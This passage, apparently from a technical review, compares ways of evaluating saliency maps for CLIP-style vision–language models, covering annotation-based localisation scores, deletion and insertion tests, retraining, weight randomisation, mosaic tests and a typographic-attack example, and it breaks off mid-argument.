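Here d is the distance from the centre and σ is a quarter of the photo's width. On a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a cut-off of 0.5 on the rescaled blob gives a box about 130 pixels wide, and a cut-off of 0.2 gives one about 196 pixels wide. Searching for the best cut-off therefore fits the blob to the objects' usual size. The search tries only a fixed list of cut-offs, so the blob's score also depends somewhat on σ.

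Chen and colleagues cite a score of 52.5 per cent for the centred blob. In their own table, only ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM beat that, by about four to five points. The comparison may be inexact, because Choe and colleagues used ImageNet-V2 for tuning and took their final results from other ImageNet photos. Even so, a score in the fifties on such photos is weak evidence that a map responds to the image at all. Chen and colleagues don't report the blob's score on COCO, which would probably be much lower because objects there vary more in size and position.

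### Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery

Zhao and colleagues compared their method, Grad-ECLIP, with others on ImageNet-S, which has outlines for 12,419 ImageNet photos in 919 categories. All the maps came from ViT-B/16. The second row shows Grad-ECLIP without its rescaled attention weight λᵢ.

| Method | Pointing game | Energy-based | Pixel accuracy | AP | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.706 | 0.566 | 0.287 |
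| Grad-ECLIP without λᵢ | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.737 | 0.516 | 0.331 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.755 | 0.461 | 0.347 |
| GAME | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.477 | 0.407 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.718 | 0.456 | 0.248 |
| M2IB | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.147 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 0.125 |
| Rollout | 0.138 | 0.284 | 0.252 | 0.335 | 0.011 |
| Raw attention | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.028 | 0.288 | 0.001 |

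Grad-ECLIP scores best on three measures and CLIP Surgery on two. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives high values to nearly the whole object, which raises its mask IoU and pixel accuracy, but also to areas outside the object, which lowers its other scores. Leaving λᵢ out of Grad-ECLIP has a similar effect, since the map then covers more of the object but its brightest point falls outside the object more often.

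The choice of cut-off may account for part of CLIP Surgery's lead in mask IoU. Grad-ECLIP has the higher AP, which combines results across all cut-offs, so it ranks object pixels above background pixels better overall. A single cut-off can still favour CLIP Surgery because its maps are more evenly bright.

The pixel accuracies are hard to interpret. Under the usual definition, a dark map would label every background pixel correctly, yet raw attention, which is dark almost everywhere, scores 0.028. The researchers may have calculated this column differently.

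Grad-ECLIP is the clear choice here for someone who wants a point on the object, perhaps to start an outlining tool. But its high score doesn't show that it explains CLIP better. Its maps come from the single-head network that Cui and Fan found almost unable to classify photos, so a map can evidently locate an object reliably even when the network that produced it can no longer classify it. Zhao and colleagues themselves write that these tests don't measure faithfulness.

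### Saints, beards and angels

CLIP learned mostly from modern web images, so paintings are a harder test. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) compares seven methods on two collections with boxes around figures and symbols. IconArt has 4,931 boxes in 10 classes, and ArtDL has 3,793 in 59. The table shows BoxAcc in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.3. Objects count as small if they fill less than 1 per cent of the painting. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the channels differently.

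| Method | IconArt, all | IconArt, small | IconArt, large | ArtDL, all | ArtDL, small | ArtDL, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8 | 8.6 | 66.2 | 52.3 | 20.7 | 74.9 |
| LeGrad | 27.2 | 8.5 | 64.4 | 43.8 | 17.8 | 70.4 |
| ScoreCAM | 24.1 | 4.3 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 6.7 | 64.6 |
| gScoreCAM | 23.4 | 6.8 | 60.2 | 38.2 | 8.9 | 66.3 |
| LayerCAM | 17.8 | 4.2 | 46.9 | 24.8 | 5.8 | 45.8 |
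| Grad-CAM++ | 15.8 | 2.8 | 44.3 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.9 | 6.7 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 27.9 |

These scores are favourable to the methods because Schneider searched for the best cut-off between 0.2 and 0.9 for each one. At a required IoU of 0.5, CLIP Surgery's overall scores fell to 14.8 on IconArt and 30.2 on ArtDL.

The gap between small and large objects is wider than most of the gaps between methods. Part of it comes from using IoU as the measure. If a map is off by 32 pixels, the width of one ViT-B/32 patch, a 160-by-160-pixel box still has an IoU of 0.67 with the correct one, but a 32-by-32-pixel box misses the object completely. Small objects make up 46 per cent of the boxes in IconArt and 19 per cent in ArtDL, which explains some of the difference between the collections. But CLIP Surgery also did worse on IconArt than on ArtDL within each size group. Schneider suggests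 that scenes such as the Crucifixion are harder because recognising them depends on their story and context.

The comparison between the top two methods, CLIP Surgery and LeGrad, is less reliable because they ran on different backbones. Schneider used ViT-B/32 for LeGrad and RN50x16 for the other six methods. LeGrad started from a 7 by 7 grid, in which a small object fills less than half a cell, while the ResNet methods had a 12 by 12 grid and a larger input image. CLIP Surgery's lead of 8.5 points on ArtDL could come from the method, the network or both.

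The averages also hide large differences between classes. Beards, angels and nudity make up well over half of IconArt's boxes, while Saint Sebastian makes up 1.7 per cent, so a method can score well without finding the subjects that most interest art historians. In the large-scale results for one class, "baby Jesus", LeGrad reached 76.8 per cent and CLIP Surgery 48.2, although CLIP Surgery scored higher overall. Schneider calls the two collections "partial ground truths".

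### Small targets on a single backbone

In *PCLM*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran every method on ViT-B/16 to avoid the problem of mixed backbones. They used 5,047 photo-category pairs in which the target fills less than 5 per cent of the image. The table gives AP in per cent for two of their four collections. For the nine-window columns, they cut each photo into nine overlapping windows, each half the photo's width and height, enlarged each window to the full input size, made a map for each and averaged the maps where they overlapped.

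| Method | VOC, whole photo | VOC, nine windows | COCO, whole photo | COCO, nine windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 43.0 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 19.6 |
| CLIP Surgery | 37.1 | 50.8 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 35.9 | 45.8 | 22.5 | 29.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 23.8 | – | 18.9 | – |
| CCI | 11.6 | – | 5.6 | – |
| gScoreCAM | 8.2 | – | 4.9 | – |
| PCLM | 44.3 | 64.0 | 27.7 | 41.7 |

LeGrad beats CLIP Surgery on whole photos, the reverse of their order on paintings, so Schneider's ranking may not generalize. The two comparisons differ in images and measure as well as backbones, so the reversal doesn't prove that the backbones caused Schneider's result.

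A random ranking of pixels has an AP of roughly the target's share of the image, which is below 5 per cent here, so gScoreCAM and CCI are close to chance on COCO. The gScoreCAM result fits its developers' warning that the method works poorly on transformers. CCI, from Agarwal and colleagues, masks groups of patches and records the drop in the score. Ye and colleagues ran it with seven groups per photo, so a small boat may share a group with much of the water around it. The water may also have affected the score more than the boat did, in which case a correct map would get a low AP.

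The nine windows help CLIP Surgery and Grad-ECLIP because each target covers about four times as many patches. They hurt LeGrad, perhaps because LeGrad rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so even a window without the target gets a bright spot. Ye and colleagues saw a similar loss of 12 to 18 points when they rescaled each window's map this way in their own method.

Users give PCLM five example images with the object outlined, rather than a text prompt. PCLM averages the patch vectors from these images into one vector for the object and one for the background. It then scores each patch of a new photo by its similarity to the object vector minus its similarity to the background vector. On whole photos, this does about as well as LeGrad, which needs only the object's name. Combining the examples with the windows produces the large gain, but raises the running time from 7 to 27 milliseconds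 on an RTX 4090.

Enlarging the windows can also make a map worse. In one photo, the AP for a chair at the edge fell from 59.4 to 1.5 per cent as a person's head and clothing became brighter than the chair. Ye and colleagues tested only photos that contain the target, so the results don't show what happens when it is absent.

PCLM is the most accurate method in this test but the least suitable for explaining a matching score, because it has no prompt to match. CLIP Surgery's maps also change their meaning when it is run on nine windows, because each window is a separate image with its own score. These methods locate small objects better partly because they no longer use the calculation that the map was meant to explain.

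### Why the object is an imperfect standard

Annotators mark where an object is, which may differ from where the evidence for it is. In an example from Choe and colleagues, a patch showing a duck's head indicates a duck with a probability of 0.9, a patch of water with 0.5, and a patch showing feet, which many other birds also have, with 0.3. A map with these values would describe the evidence perfectly, but no cut-off would outline the duck, because any cut-off low enough to include the feet would also include the water.

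They prove that a perfect outline is possible only if every kind of patch on the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every kind of patch in the background. The balance between feet and water depends on the data:

p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water) = [p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] ÷ [p(feet) / p(water)]

Duck photos show far more water than feet, which lowers the first ratio on the right. Adding photos of water without ducks to the training data would make water a weaker sign of ducks and help with localisation, but it would do so by changing what the model learns. If a model has already learned to associate ducks with water, a faithful map must highlight some of the water and therefore lose points against human annotations of the duck.

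Many prompts also have no agreed location in an image. Zhao and colleagues made maps for "holding" and "standing", and Schneider for "lustful". A box around the whole person would be too large for "holding", and no box seems right for "lustful" or for a style such as "a watercolour". Tests with boxes are therefore limited to nouns, although people also search for images by action or mood.

Annotations can be incomplete or wrong even for nouns. The prompt "left foot" fits three feet in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*, including one in deep shadow and one severed at the edge of the canvas. The people Schneider asked to mark it probably noticed only the most prominent. Schneider therefore doesn't think a map should be rejected merely because it shows only the most obvious example.

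A low score may be the fault of either the map or the model. In Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*, where two thieves hang beside Christ, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM faintly marked both men for the prompt "thief", while LeGrad marked only the feet of one. Schneider concludes that CLIP has no stable concept of a thief that carries over to such scenes, and that no saliency method can recover what the model lacks. That is plausible, but the maps may also disagree because some of them are wrong. Masking each thief and rerunning CLIP would help to decide, because a clear drop in CLIP's score for "thief" would show that the figures affected it.

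### The case for using annotations anyway

Human annotations can help test whether a map explains CLIP's score, not just whether it locates the object, because they reveal maps that don't depend on the prompt. If a photo contains a dog and a frisbee, the bright area should usually move when the prompt changes from one to the other. Attention rollout and the centred blob fail this test because they produce the same map for both prompts. A method that fails on many such photos, with prompts that CLIP handles well, probably doesn't explain the score. Photos of a single object provide weaker evidence, because a map can match the annotation without depending on the prompt.

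Comparing methods on the same network also makes it easier to tell whether a fault lies in the method or in CLIP. If two methods explain the same CLIP score for the same photo and prompt, a weakness in CLIP can't by itself explain why one map highlights the dog and the other doesn't. The map that highlights the background may still be right, but a large and consistent gap between the methods needs an explanation. This advantage is lost when the methods are tested on different backbones.

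Finally, comparing a map with an annotator's box doesn't require altering the photo. Deletion and insertion tests measure more directly what the score depended on, but they show CLIP images with pieces missing, and CLIP's response to the damage can affect the result. Researchers can also reuse the same boxes for every new method with almost no extra work.

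## Deletion and insertion tests

A map can outline the dog well and still misidentify what CLIP's output depended on. *RISE* introduced two tests of this dependence that need no human annotations. Both alter the photo's pixels in the order the map ranks them and track how the model's output changes.

### Two curves and the areas under them

The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and reruns the model after each step. If the output depended on those pixels, it falls steeply at the start. The insertion test begins with a blank image and restores the photo's pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the output rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve, which for N equal steps is roughly the average output:

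Deletion = (1/N) Σₙ f(photo without the pixels of the first n steps)

Insertion = (1/N) Σₙ f(blank image plus the pixels of the first n steps)

Here f is the model's output. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose one map ranks the four regions of the beach photo dog, sand, frisbee, sky, and another ranks them the other way round. With invented matching scores for "a dog", deletion gives:

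| Order of removal | 1 region gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | All gone | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, sand, frisbee, sky | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Sky, frisbee, sand, dog | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.2425 |

The map with the lower deletion mean has the better ranking. If the blank image has the same fill as the deleted regions, insertion produces the same images as deletion in reverse. For instance, showing only the dog is the same as removing the sky, frisbee and sand. Restoring the regions in the first map's order therefore gives 0.24, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.28, and the second map's order gives a mean of 0.2125. Subtracting the deletion mean from the insertion mean gives a single score, 0.105 for the first map and −0.03 for the second.

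Researchers choose f differently. *RISE* used the probability of a class, and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaced it with a similarity score between the original detection and the model's output for the altered image. For CLIP, f can be the matching score, a class probability or the accuracy over many photos, and the choice can change which map scores best. In the earlier example with "a wolf", masking the sand lowered the dog and wolf scores equally, while masking the frisbee left the dog score barely above the wolf score. A map that ranks the sand above the frisbee is right about the matching score, but a map with the opposite order would do better on a test based on accuracy.

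### Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet and COCO

Zhao and colleagues used accuracy. They ran both tests with ViT-B/16 on the 50,000 photos of the ImageNet validation set, removing or restoring 0.5 per cent of the pixels at each step and then having CLIP choose among all 1,000 class names. They repeated the tests on COCO photos with captions. There, f is the share of cases in which CLIP ranked the correct photo first for a caption (image retrieval) or the correct caption first for a photo (text retrieval).

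In the table, "difference" means insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. The ImageNet maps use the true class as the prompt.

| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet difference | Image retrieval difference | Text retrieval difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| Grad-ECLIP without λᵢ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
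| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | −0.037 | −0.061 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | −0.017 | 0.012 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.033 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | −0.065 | −0.052 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | −0.046 | −0.038 |

(The paper's own table of COCO differences has two columns in the wrong order. The values here agree with its deletion and insertion scores.)

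Grad-ECLIP has the largest difference in all three tests. On ImageNet, its lead over CLIP Surgery comes from deletion, since the two are level on insertion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletion steps often miss the most important pixels. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes the same trade-off in a method for ordinary classifiers, where spread-out maps do better at insertion because they bring in secondary evidence, and sharper maps do better at deletion. Ranking by deletion alone, rather than by the difference between the two scores, would put MaskCLIP above CLIP Surgery and Grad-CAM above M2IB.

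The methods rank in the same order on ImageNet when the prompt is the class CLIP predicted. Most text-dependent methods do slightly worse with that prompt, but M2IB's scores are identical to three decimals. This may mean that its maps hardly changed with the prompt in this experiment.

On COCO, CLIP Surgery falls from second place to fifth of eight in image retrieval and seventh in text retrieval. In text retrieval it does worse than raw attention and rollout, which produce the same map for every caption. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the fall. One possible reason is that a caption describes several things, and finding the right photo among similar ones may depend on details outside the main object, where CLIP Surgery's ranking is less reliable.

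Grad-ECLIP's lead also shrinks on COCO. In text retrieval, MaskCLIP has a slightly better deletion score (0.152 against 0.155) and GAME a slightly better insertion score (0.210 against 0.206). The attention weight λᵢ also matters more on COCO. Removing it reduces Grad-ECLIP's positive difference by 0.019 on ImageNet, but nearly to zero in COCO image retrieval and below zero in text retrieval. Cui and Fan's view that the gradient contributes most to Grad-ECLIP's performance therefore fits the ImageNet results better than the COCO results.

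These rankings differ from the ones based on outlines. MaskCLIP's brightest point missed the object far more often than CLIP Surgery's, but MaskCLIP beat CLIP Surgery in both COCO tests.

### What the comparison leaves open

Zhao and colleagues stopped after 100 steps, when they had removed or restored half the pixels. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that other studies have stopped at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent. Stopping early changes the difference to expect from a random ranking. Over the full range, that difference would be about zero, because both tests would use equally damaged images. In the first half, however, the deletion images keep at least half their pixels and the insertion images contain at most half. CLIP will usually do better on the deletion images, so a random ranking would have a negative difference.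 M2IB's −0.028 therefore doesn't show that it does worse than chance.

Including a random ranking in the table would show what score to expect by chance. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) includes a random baseline in a test on 2,000 ImageNet photos. In one set of results, the random baseline had an insertion score of 0.233, while RISE had 0.546 and occlusion scored below random at 0.154.

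Zhao and colleagues also left out perturbation methods, partly because of how much computation they need. The omission matters because these methods rank regions by how the output changes when parts of the image are missing, which is close to what the tests measure. Gu and colleagues later compared RISE and Grad-ECLIP on CLIP's ViT-L/14 with methods that search for the best regions, and reported that the search methods did much better than all the others.

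Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for most of Grad-ECLIP's leads. Their test pairs the two methods' results at each of the curve's 100 steps and treats the steps as independent samples. The steps aren't independent, because the image at step 51 is the image at step 50 with slightly fewer pixels. A low p-value therefore shows that one curve stayed above the other, but not that the same would happen with new photos.

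This flaw matters little for ImageNet, where Grad-ECLIP leads CLIP Surgery by 6.7 percentage points and the standard error of an accuracy measured on 50,000 photos is at most about 0.2 points. On COCO, Grad-ECLIP leads MaskCLIP by only 2.3 points in image retrieval and 1.3 in text retrieval, so a test that compares the methods photo by photo would be more useful there.

Zhao and colleagues were also testing their own method, Grad-ECLIP, and they justify using only the last layer with the same COCO test they use to compare it with its rivals. Using four layers lowers Grad-ECLIP's image retrieval difference from 0.033 to −0.044, below CLIP Surgery's. A rival with equally sensitive settings could rank several places lower if nobody tuned it for this test.

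### M2IB's own evaluation

M2IB has such settings, and its developers rank it much higher. Wang and colleagues tested it with ViT-B/32 on 2,000 web photos with captions, using three measures:

- Confidence drop multiplies the photo by the map, which darkens the unimportant areas, and records how far the matching score falls. A rise counts as zero. Lower is better.
- Confidence increase is the share of photos whose matching score rises after this multiplication. Higher is better.
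- ROAR+ fine-tunes CLIP on photos without the highlighted regions and records the relative increase in its error on intact photos. Higher is better.

The image results are percentages and include Kernel SHAP, a perturbation method that estimates each region's average contribution over many combinations of visible regions.

| Method | Confidence drop | Confidence increase | ROAR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
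| M2IB | 1.11 | 41.55 | 10.59 |
| RISE | 1.12 | 35.72 | 3.15 |
| GAME | 1.63 | 37.41 | 7.66 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.94 | 25.18 | 1.56 |
| Pixel gradients | 1.99 | 22.95 | 6.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.96 | 17.84 | 2.29 |

The two evaluations' results differ less than the rankings suggest. In Zhao and colleagues' ImageNet test, four methods beat M2IB: Grad-ECLIP, CLIP Surgery, MaskCLIP and GAME. Wang and colleagues tested only GAME from this group, so the disagreement is over whether GAME beats M2IB. Both teams place M2IB above Grad-CAM.

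Differences between the measures partly explain this. Confidence drop keeps only the highlighted regions and tests whether they are enough for a good match, which is close to what M2IB optimises when it filters features. Deletion removes those regions and tests whether the match gets worse. Suppose a dog's head or body alone is enough for a good match, and M2IB highlights only the head. The matching score then stays high when only the head is visible, which is a good result on confidence drop, but it also stays high when the head is removed, which is a bad result on deletion. M2IB's ImageNet scores are consistent with this explanation, since its insertion score is level with MaskCLIP's but its deletion score is worse than even Grad-CAM's.

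Confidence drop depends on both the overall brightness of the map and the order of its pixels. A completely white map leaves the photo unchanged, so it gets a perfect drop of zero, though its confidence increase is also zero. Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the pixels, so making a map brighter doesn't improve its score.

Settings probably account for some of the rest. Wang and colleagues chose M2IB's settings using ROAR+, one of the three measures on which they then compared it with other methods. M2IB's maps change with its settings, so poorly chosen settings could reduce its lead. Zhao and colleagues ran M2IB on a different backbone, where the original settings may not be the best.

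Their results for captions suggest a more serious problem, either unsuitable settings for M2IB or a fault in its implementation. They removed or restored five words, one at a time, and measured retrieval. M2IB's insertion score for image retrieval was 0.005, compared with 0.007 for raw attention and 0.129 for Grad-ECLIP. Yet in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, M2IB had the best ROAR+ result for captions and tied for the lowest confidence drop.

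Perturbation methods did well on some of Wang and colleagues' measures. On the captions of 500 chest X-rays, RISE raised the matching score in 57.2 per cent of cases and M2IB in 35.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues point out that a short caption has few words to mask, so RISE can try most combinations. But on the images, RISE had the worst confidence drop of the six methods.

### Damaged images and the choice of fill

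When deleting part of an image changes CLIP's output, the cause may be that the altered image is unlike those CLIP was trained on, rather than the loss of the deleted content. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises this objection to both the deletion and insertion tests.

Every method removes the same number of pixels, but the maps don't all damage the photo in the same way. A noisy map makes thousands of tiny holes, while a smooth one cuts out a single block, and CLIP may react differently to the two regardless of what the removed pixels showed. Comparing a map with a random ranking therefore may not show how much of the fall in score comes from damage alone.

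Another option is to give deletion more weight. *Making Sense of Dependence* argues that deletion starts from the real photo and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts far from the photo, with an arbitrary image such as a black one. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* adds that the first steps largely determine both scores. Giving deletion more weight would favour Grad-ECLIP, whose ImageNet lead comes from deletion.

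The results can also depend on whether the removed pixels are replaced with black, a blur or the image's mean colour, because each removes different information. For example, Grad-ECLIP's maps suggest that CLIP recognises a banana largely by its yellow colour. Blurring the banana would leave much of the yellow in place, so CLIP might still recognise it, and a map that had marked the right pixels would then get a worse score. Painting the banana black removes the colour but leaves the shape visible. Using the mean colour changes very little in an area that is already close to that colour.

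Zhao and colleagues describe the test without naming their fill. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* allows different kinds of masking for deletion and insertion, in which case the two tests no longer pass through the same images. The best remedy is to repeat the comparison with several fills and trust only the rankings that hold under all of them.

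### Retraining the model

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which avoids testing a model on a kind of image it wasn't trained on. The researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a collection, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the new model couldn't find elsewhere.

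*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of new models, so its results depend more on which features of the dataset are useful than on which ones the original model used. For the horse classifier that relied on a watermark, a faithful map highlights the watermark, and deleting it makes the classifier fail. But a new classifier trained without watermarks could learn to recognise the horses themselves and remain accurate, so ROAR would score the faithful map poorly. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

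Retraining also has weaknesses. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, removing exactly the pixels that show a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, have a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* fits this finding. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM scored slightly better than their own method because its maps were smoother, and the gap closed when they smoothed their maps.

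Retraining takes a lot of compute even for small models. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, which makes 120 training runs. This would have taken too much compute on ImageNet, so the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. Retraining CLIP for every method and level isn't practical.

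ROAR+, the version by Wang and colleagues, fine-tunes the existing CLIP on 80 per cent of the test pairs, or 1,600 captioned web photos with parts removed, and measures the error on the rest, which are left intact. Every saliency method is therefore scored on the same images, and the model can't use the shape of a hole as a clue during the test. However, the model is now trained on damaged images and tested on undamaged ones, which is the reverse of the mismatch that ROAR was meant to remove. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that can already recognise dogs, so a larger error may mean that the altered photos contained too little to learn from, or that training on them erased some of what CLIP had learned before.

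### Methods that optimise the score

Developers can improve their results on a commonly used test by designing for it. Imran and Lee used measures of explanation quality to choose the settings of MMEL, their extension of Grad-ECLIP. They claim a 17.2 per cent lower deletion score than Grad-ECLIP and a 21.5 per cent higher insertion score. In their ImageNet table, with the true class as the prompt, MMEL's deletion score is only 4.8 per cent lower (0.2346 against 0.2464), and its insertion score is slightly worse. With the predicted class, Grad-ECLIP has the larger difference between insertion and deletion scores, 0.113 against 0.099.

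The figures for the older methods in that table match those of Zhao and colleagues, so they aren't an independent replication. It is also unclear whether MMEL ran on the same backbone, because Imran and Lee name ViT-B/32 as their image encoder but describe 197 vectors per image, which is the number for ViT-B/16.

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* trains the classifier itself so that its explanations score well in both tests. This can produce a model that is easier to explain, but it doesn't help explain an existing model like CLIP.

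Search methods optimise the score most directly. Greedy search tries to make the insertion curve rise as fast as possible. Gu and colleagues themselves write that such searches optimise the order in which the insertion and deletion tests add or remove parts of the image. The table shows their 2026 results for CLIP's RN101 on photos it classified correctly, with class probability as f. CoPAIR and TRACE are their two methods for choosing the search's starting set.

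| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 0.3392 | 0.2097 | 0.1295 |
| RISE | 0.4502 | 0.1107 | 0.3395 |
| Greedy search | 0.6677 | 0.0462 | 0.6215 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.6852 | 0.0718 | 0.6134 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy search | 0.7038 | 0.0746 | 0.6292 |

Greedy search beats RISE by a wide margin on both tests. The starting sets raise the insertion score further but worsen the deletion score, as they did on ViT-L/14. The difference between the two scores grows by less than 0.01 with CoPAIR and shrinks with TRACE, so the higher insertion score does not show that the ranking is more faithful overall.

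The results of search are still true of CLIP. If eight regions restore most of the class probability by themselves, they are sufficient, however the method found them. Search therefore optimises the right thing for a user who wants a small set of sufficient regions. Its scores also show how much room faster methods have to improve. On RN101, RISE's difference is a little over half of greedy search's.

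Such a score is much weaker evidence of what CLIP's output for the intact photo depended on. A search might choose a patch of fur because it looks like a dog on an otherwise blank image, even though the fur has little effect on the output for the full photo, where the dog's face is visible. Searching with one fill and testing with another would show whether the chosen regions matter beyond the images used to select them.

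## Tests in which the model's evidence is known or altered

Deletion and insertion tests compare maps with one another, but nobody knows beforehand what the right map for a photo is. Some researchers therefore alter the model or construct the image so that they know part of the answer. For example, a map for "a dog" should change if they erase what CLIP has learned about dogs, and in a mosaic of four photos it should highlight the one that contains a dog.

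### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and then making the map again. If the new map for "a dog" still looks like the original, the map can't depend much on what the network learned. A related test compares the map with one from a network trained on randomised labels. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that some saliency methods fail these tests because their maps hardly change.

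A map can stay much the same after the model's weights are randomised if it mainly reflects the photo. Dogs usually stand out from their surroundings, so a method that mostly reproduces the photo's edges will outline a dog whatever the weights are. The result looks convincing and may overlap well with an annotator's outline.

A researcher can randomise either of CLIP's two encoders. Randomising the text encoder makes the prompt's vector meaningless, so any map that depends on the prompt should change. Attention rollout would fail this test because it never uses the prompt, but its map could still change when the image encoder is randomised. A thorough test of a method for CLIP therefore has to include both encoders.

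Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that a map is faithful, because the map may depend on the trained weights and still misrepresent how CLIP uses them. For example, Grad-ECLIP's maps could change completely when the weights are randomised and still explain its single-head network instead of CLIP.

### Mosaics with one right tile

The grid pointing game joins photos of different classes into a mosaic and makes a map for each class. *ALign Once to Explain* uses mosaics of two by two photos, each of which the model classifies correctly and confidently on its own. The score for class i is:

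Lᵢ = sum of positive map values in tile i / sum of positive map values in the whole mosaic

If a mosaic shows a dog, a sofa, a boat and a clock, and the positive values of the map for "a dog" add up to 6 in the dog's tile, 2 in the sofa's and 1 in each of the others, the score is 0.6. An even map scores 0.25. Any map that ignores the prompt also averages 0.25 over the four prompts, because its shares of the four tiles add up to 1. Attention rollout and the centred blob ignore the prompt, so they can't do better than chance on average.

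Unlike a test with annotated outlines, the mosaic test doesn't penalise a map for highlighting the context around an object. If the dog is on a beach, the map loses no points for highlighting the sand, which is in the same tile. However, the test assumes that the other tiles don't affect the matching score. A vision transformer exchanges information across the whole mosaic, and a sofa in another tile might raise the score for "a dog" if many dogs in the training photos lay on sofas. A faithful map would then lose points for highlighting the sofa. Masking the other tiles and rerunning the model would reveal such cases.

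*ALign Once to Explain* tests SigLIP2, a newer model that, like CLIP, has separate encoders for images and texts, and DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. The table shows scores in per cent, with chance at 25. AttnLRP divides the model's output among the inputs layer by layer, and integrated gradients adds up pixel gradients along a path from a baseline image to the photo.

| Model | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients | LeGrad | GAME | Replacement encoder's own maps |
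|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 54.43 | 38.76 | – | – | 81.04 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 47.95 | 38.03 | – | – | 78.20 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 62.02 | 36.24 | 33.69 | 34.44 | 82.69 |

On SigLIP2, even AttnLRP puts about half of its positive values in the wrong tiles. LeGrad and GAME score close to chance on DINOv3, but the researchers found them too computationally demanding to run on SigLIP2. Their low scores on DINOv3 may not carry over to a model that compares images with text.

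The last column comes from a different network. The researchers trained a replacement image encoder to produce nearly the same vectors as the original. The combined effect of its layers can be written as W(x)x, where x is the image and W(x) is a matrix of weights specific to that image, so the map can be read directly from the weights. With SigLIP2's ViT-B/16, the replacement's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 77.20 per cent, compared with 78.07 per cent for the original. The replacement suits developers who can deploy a new encoder, but its maps don't explain the scores of a SigLIP2 model already in use.

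The ranking also depends on the test. When the researchers instead removed the highest-ranked blocks of pixels, the maps that scored best on SigLIP2 came from applying LIME, a perturbation method, to the original model.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

A mosaic has a different right answer for each prompt. A similar situation arises in typographic attacks, which Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2021. Someone adds written words to a scene, and CLIP treats them as evidence for the thing they name.

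In one example, CLIP classified a photo of a Granny Smith apple as "Granny Smith" with a probability of 85.6 per cent and as "iPod" with 0.4 per cent. When a paper label reading "iPod" was put on the apple, "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1 per cent and "iPod" rose to 99.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues later made gScoreCAM maps of the labelled apple. The map for "Granny Smith" still highlighted the apple, and the map for "iPod" highlighted the label. They concluded that CLIP had distinguished the two objects and was wrong only because the classification allowed one answer for a scene with several objects.

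The maps don't establish this, because each explains a single prompt's score and the mistake depends on the difference between two scores. At a scale factor of 100, the published probabilities imply that "Granny Smith" led by about 0.054 without the label and trailed by about 0.069 with it. The label therefore shifted the difference between the two cosines by about 0.12. It could have done so in more than one way, as these invented scores show:

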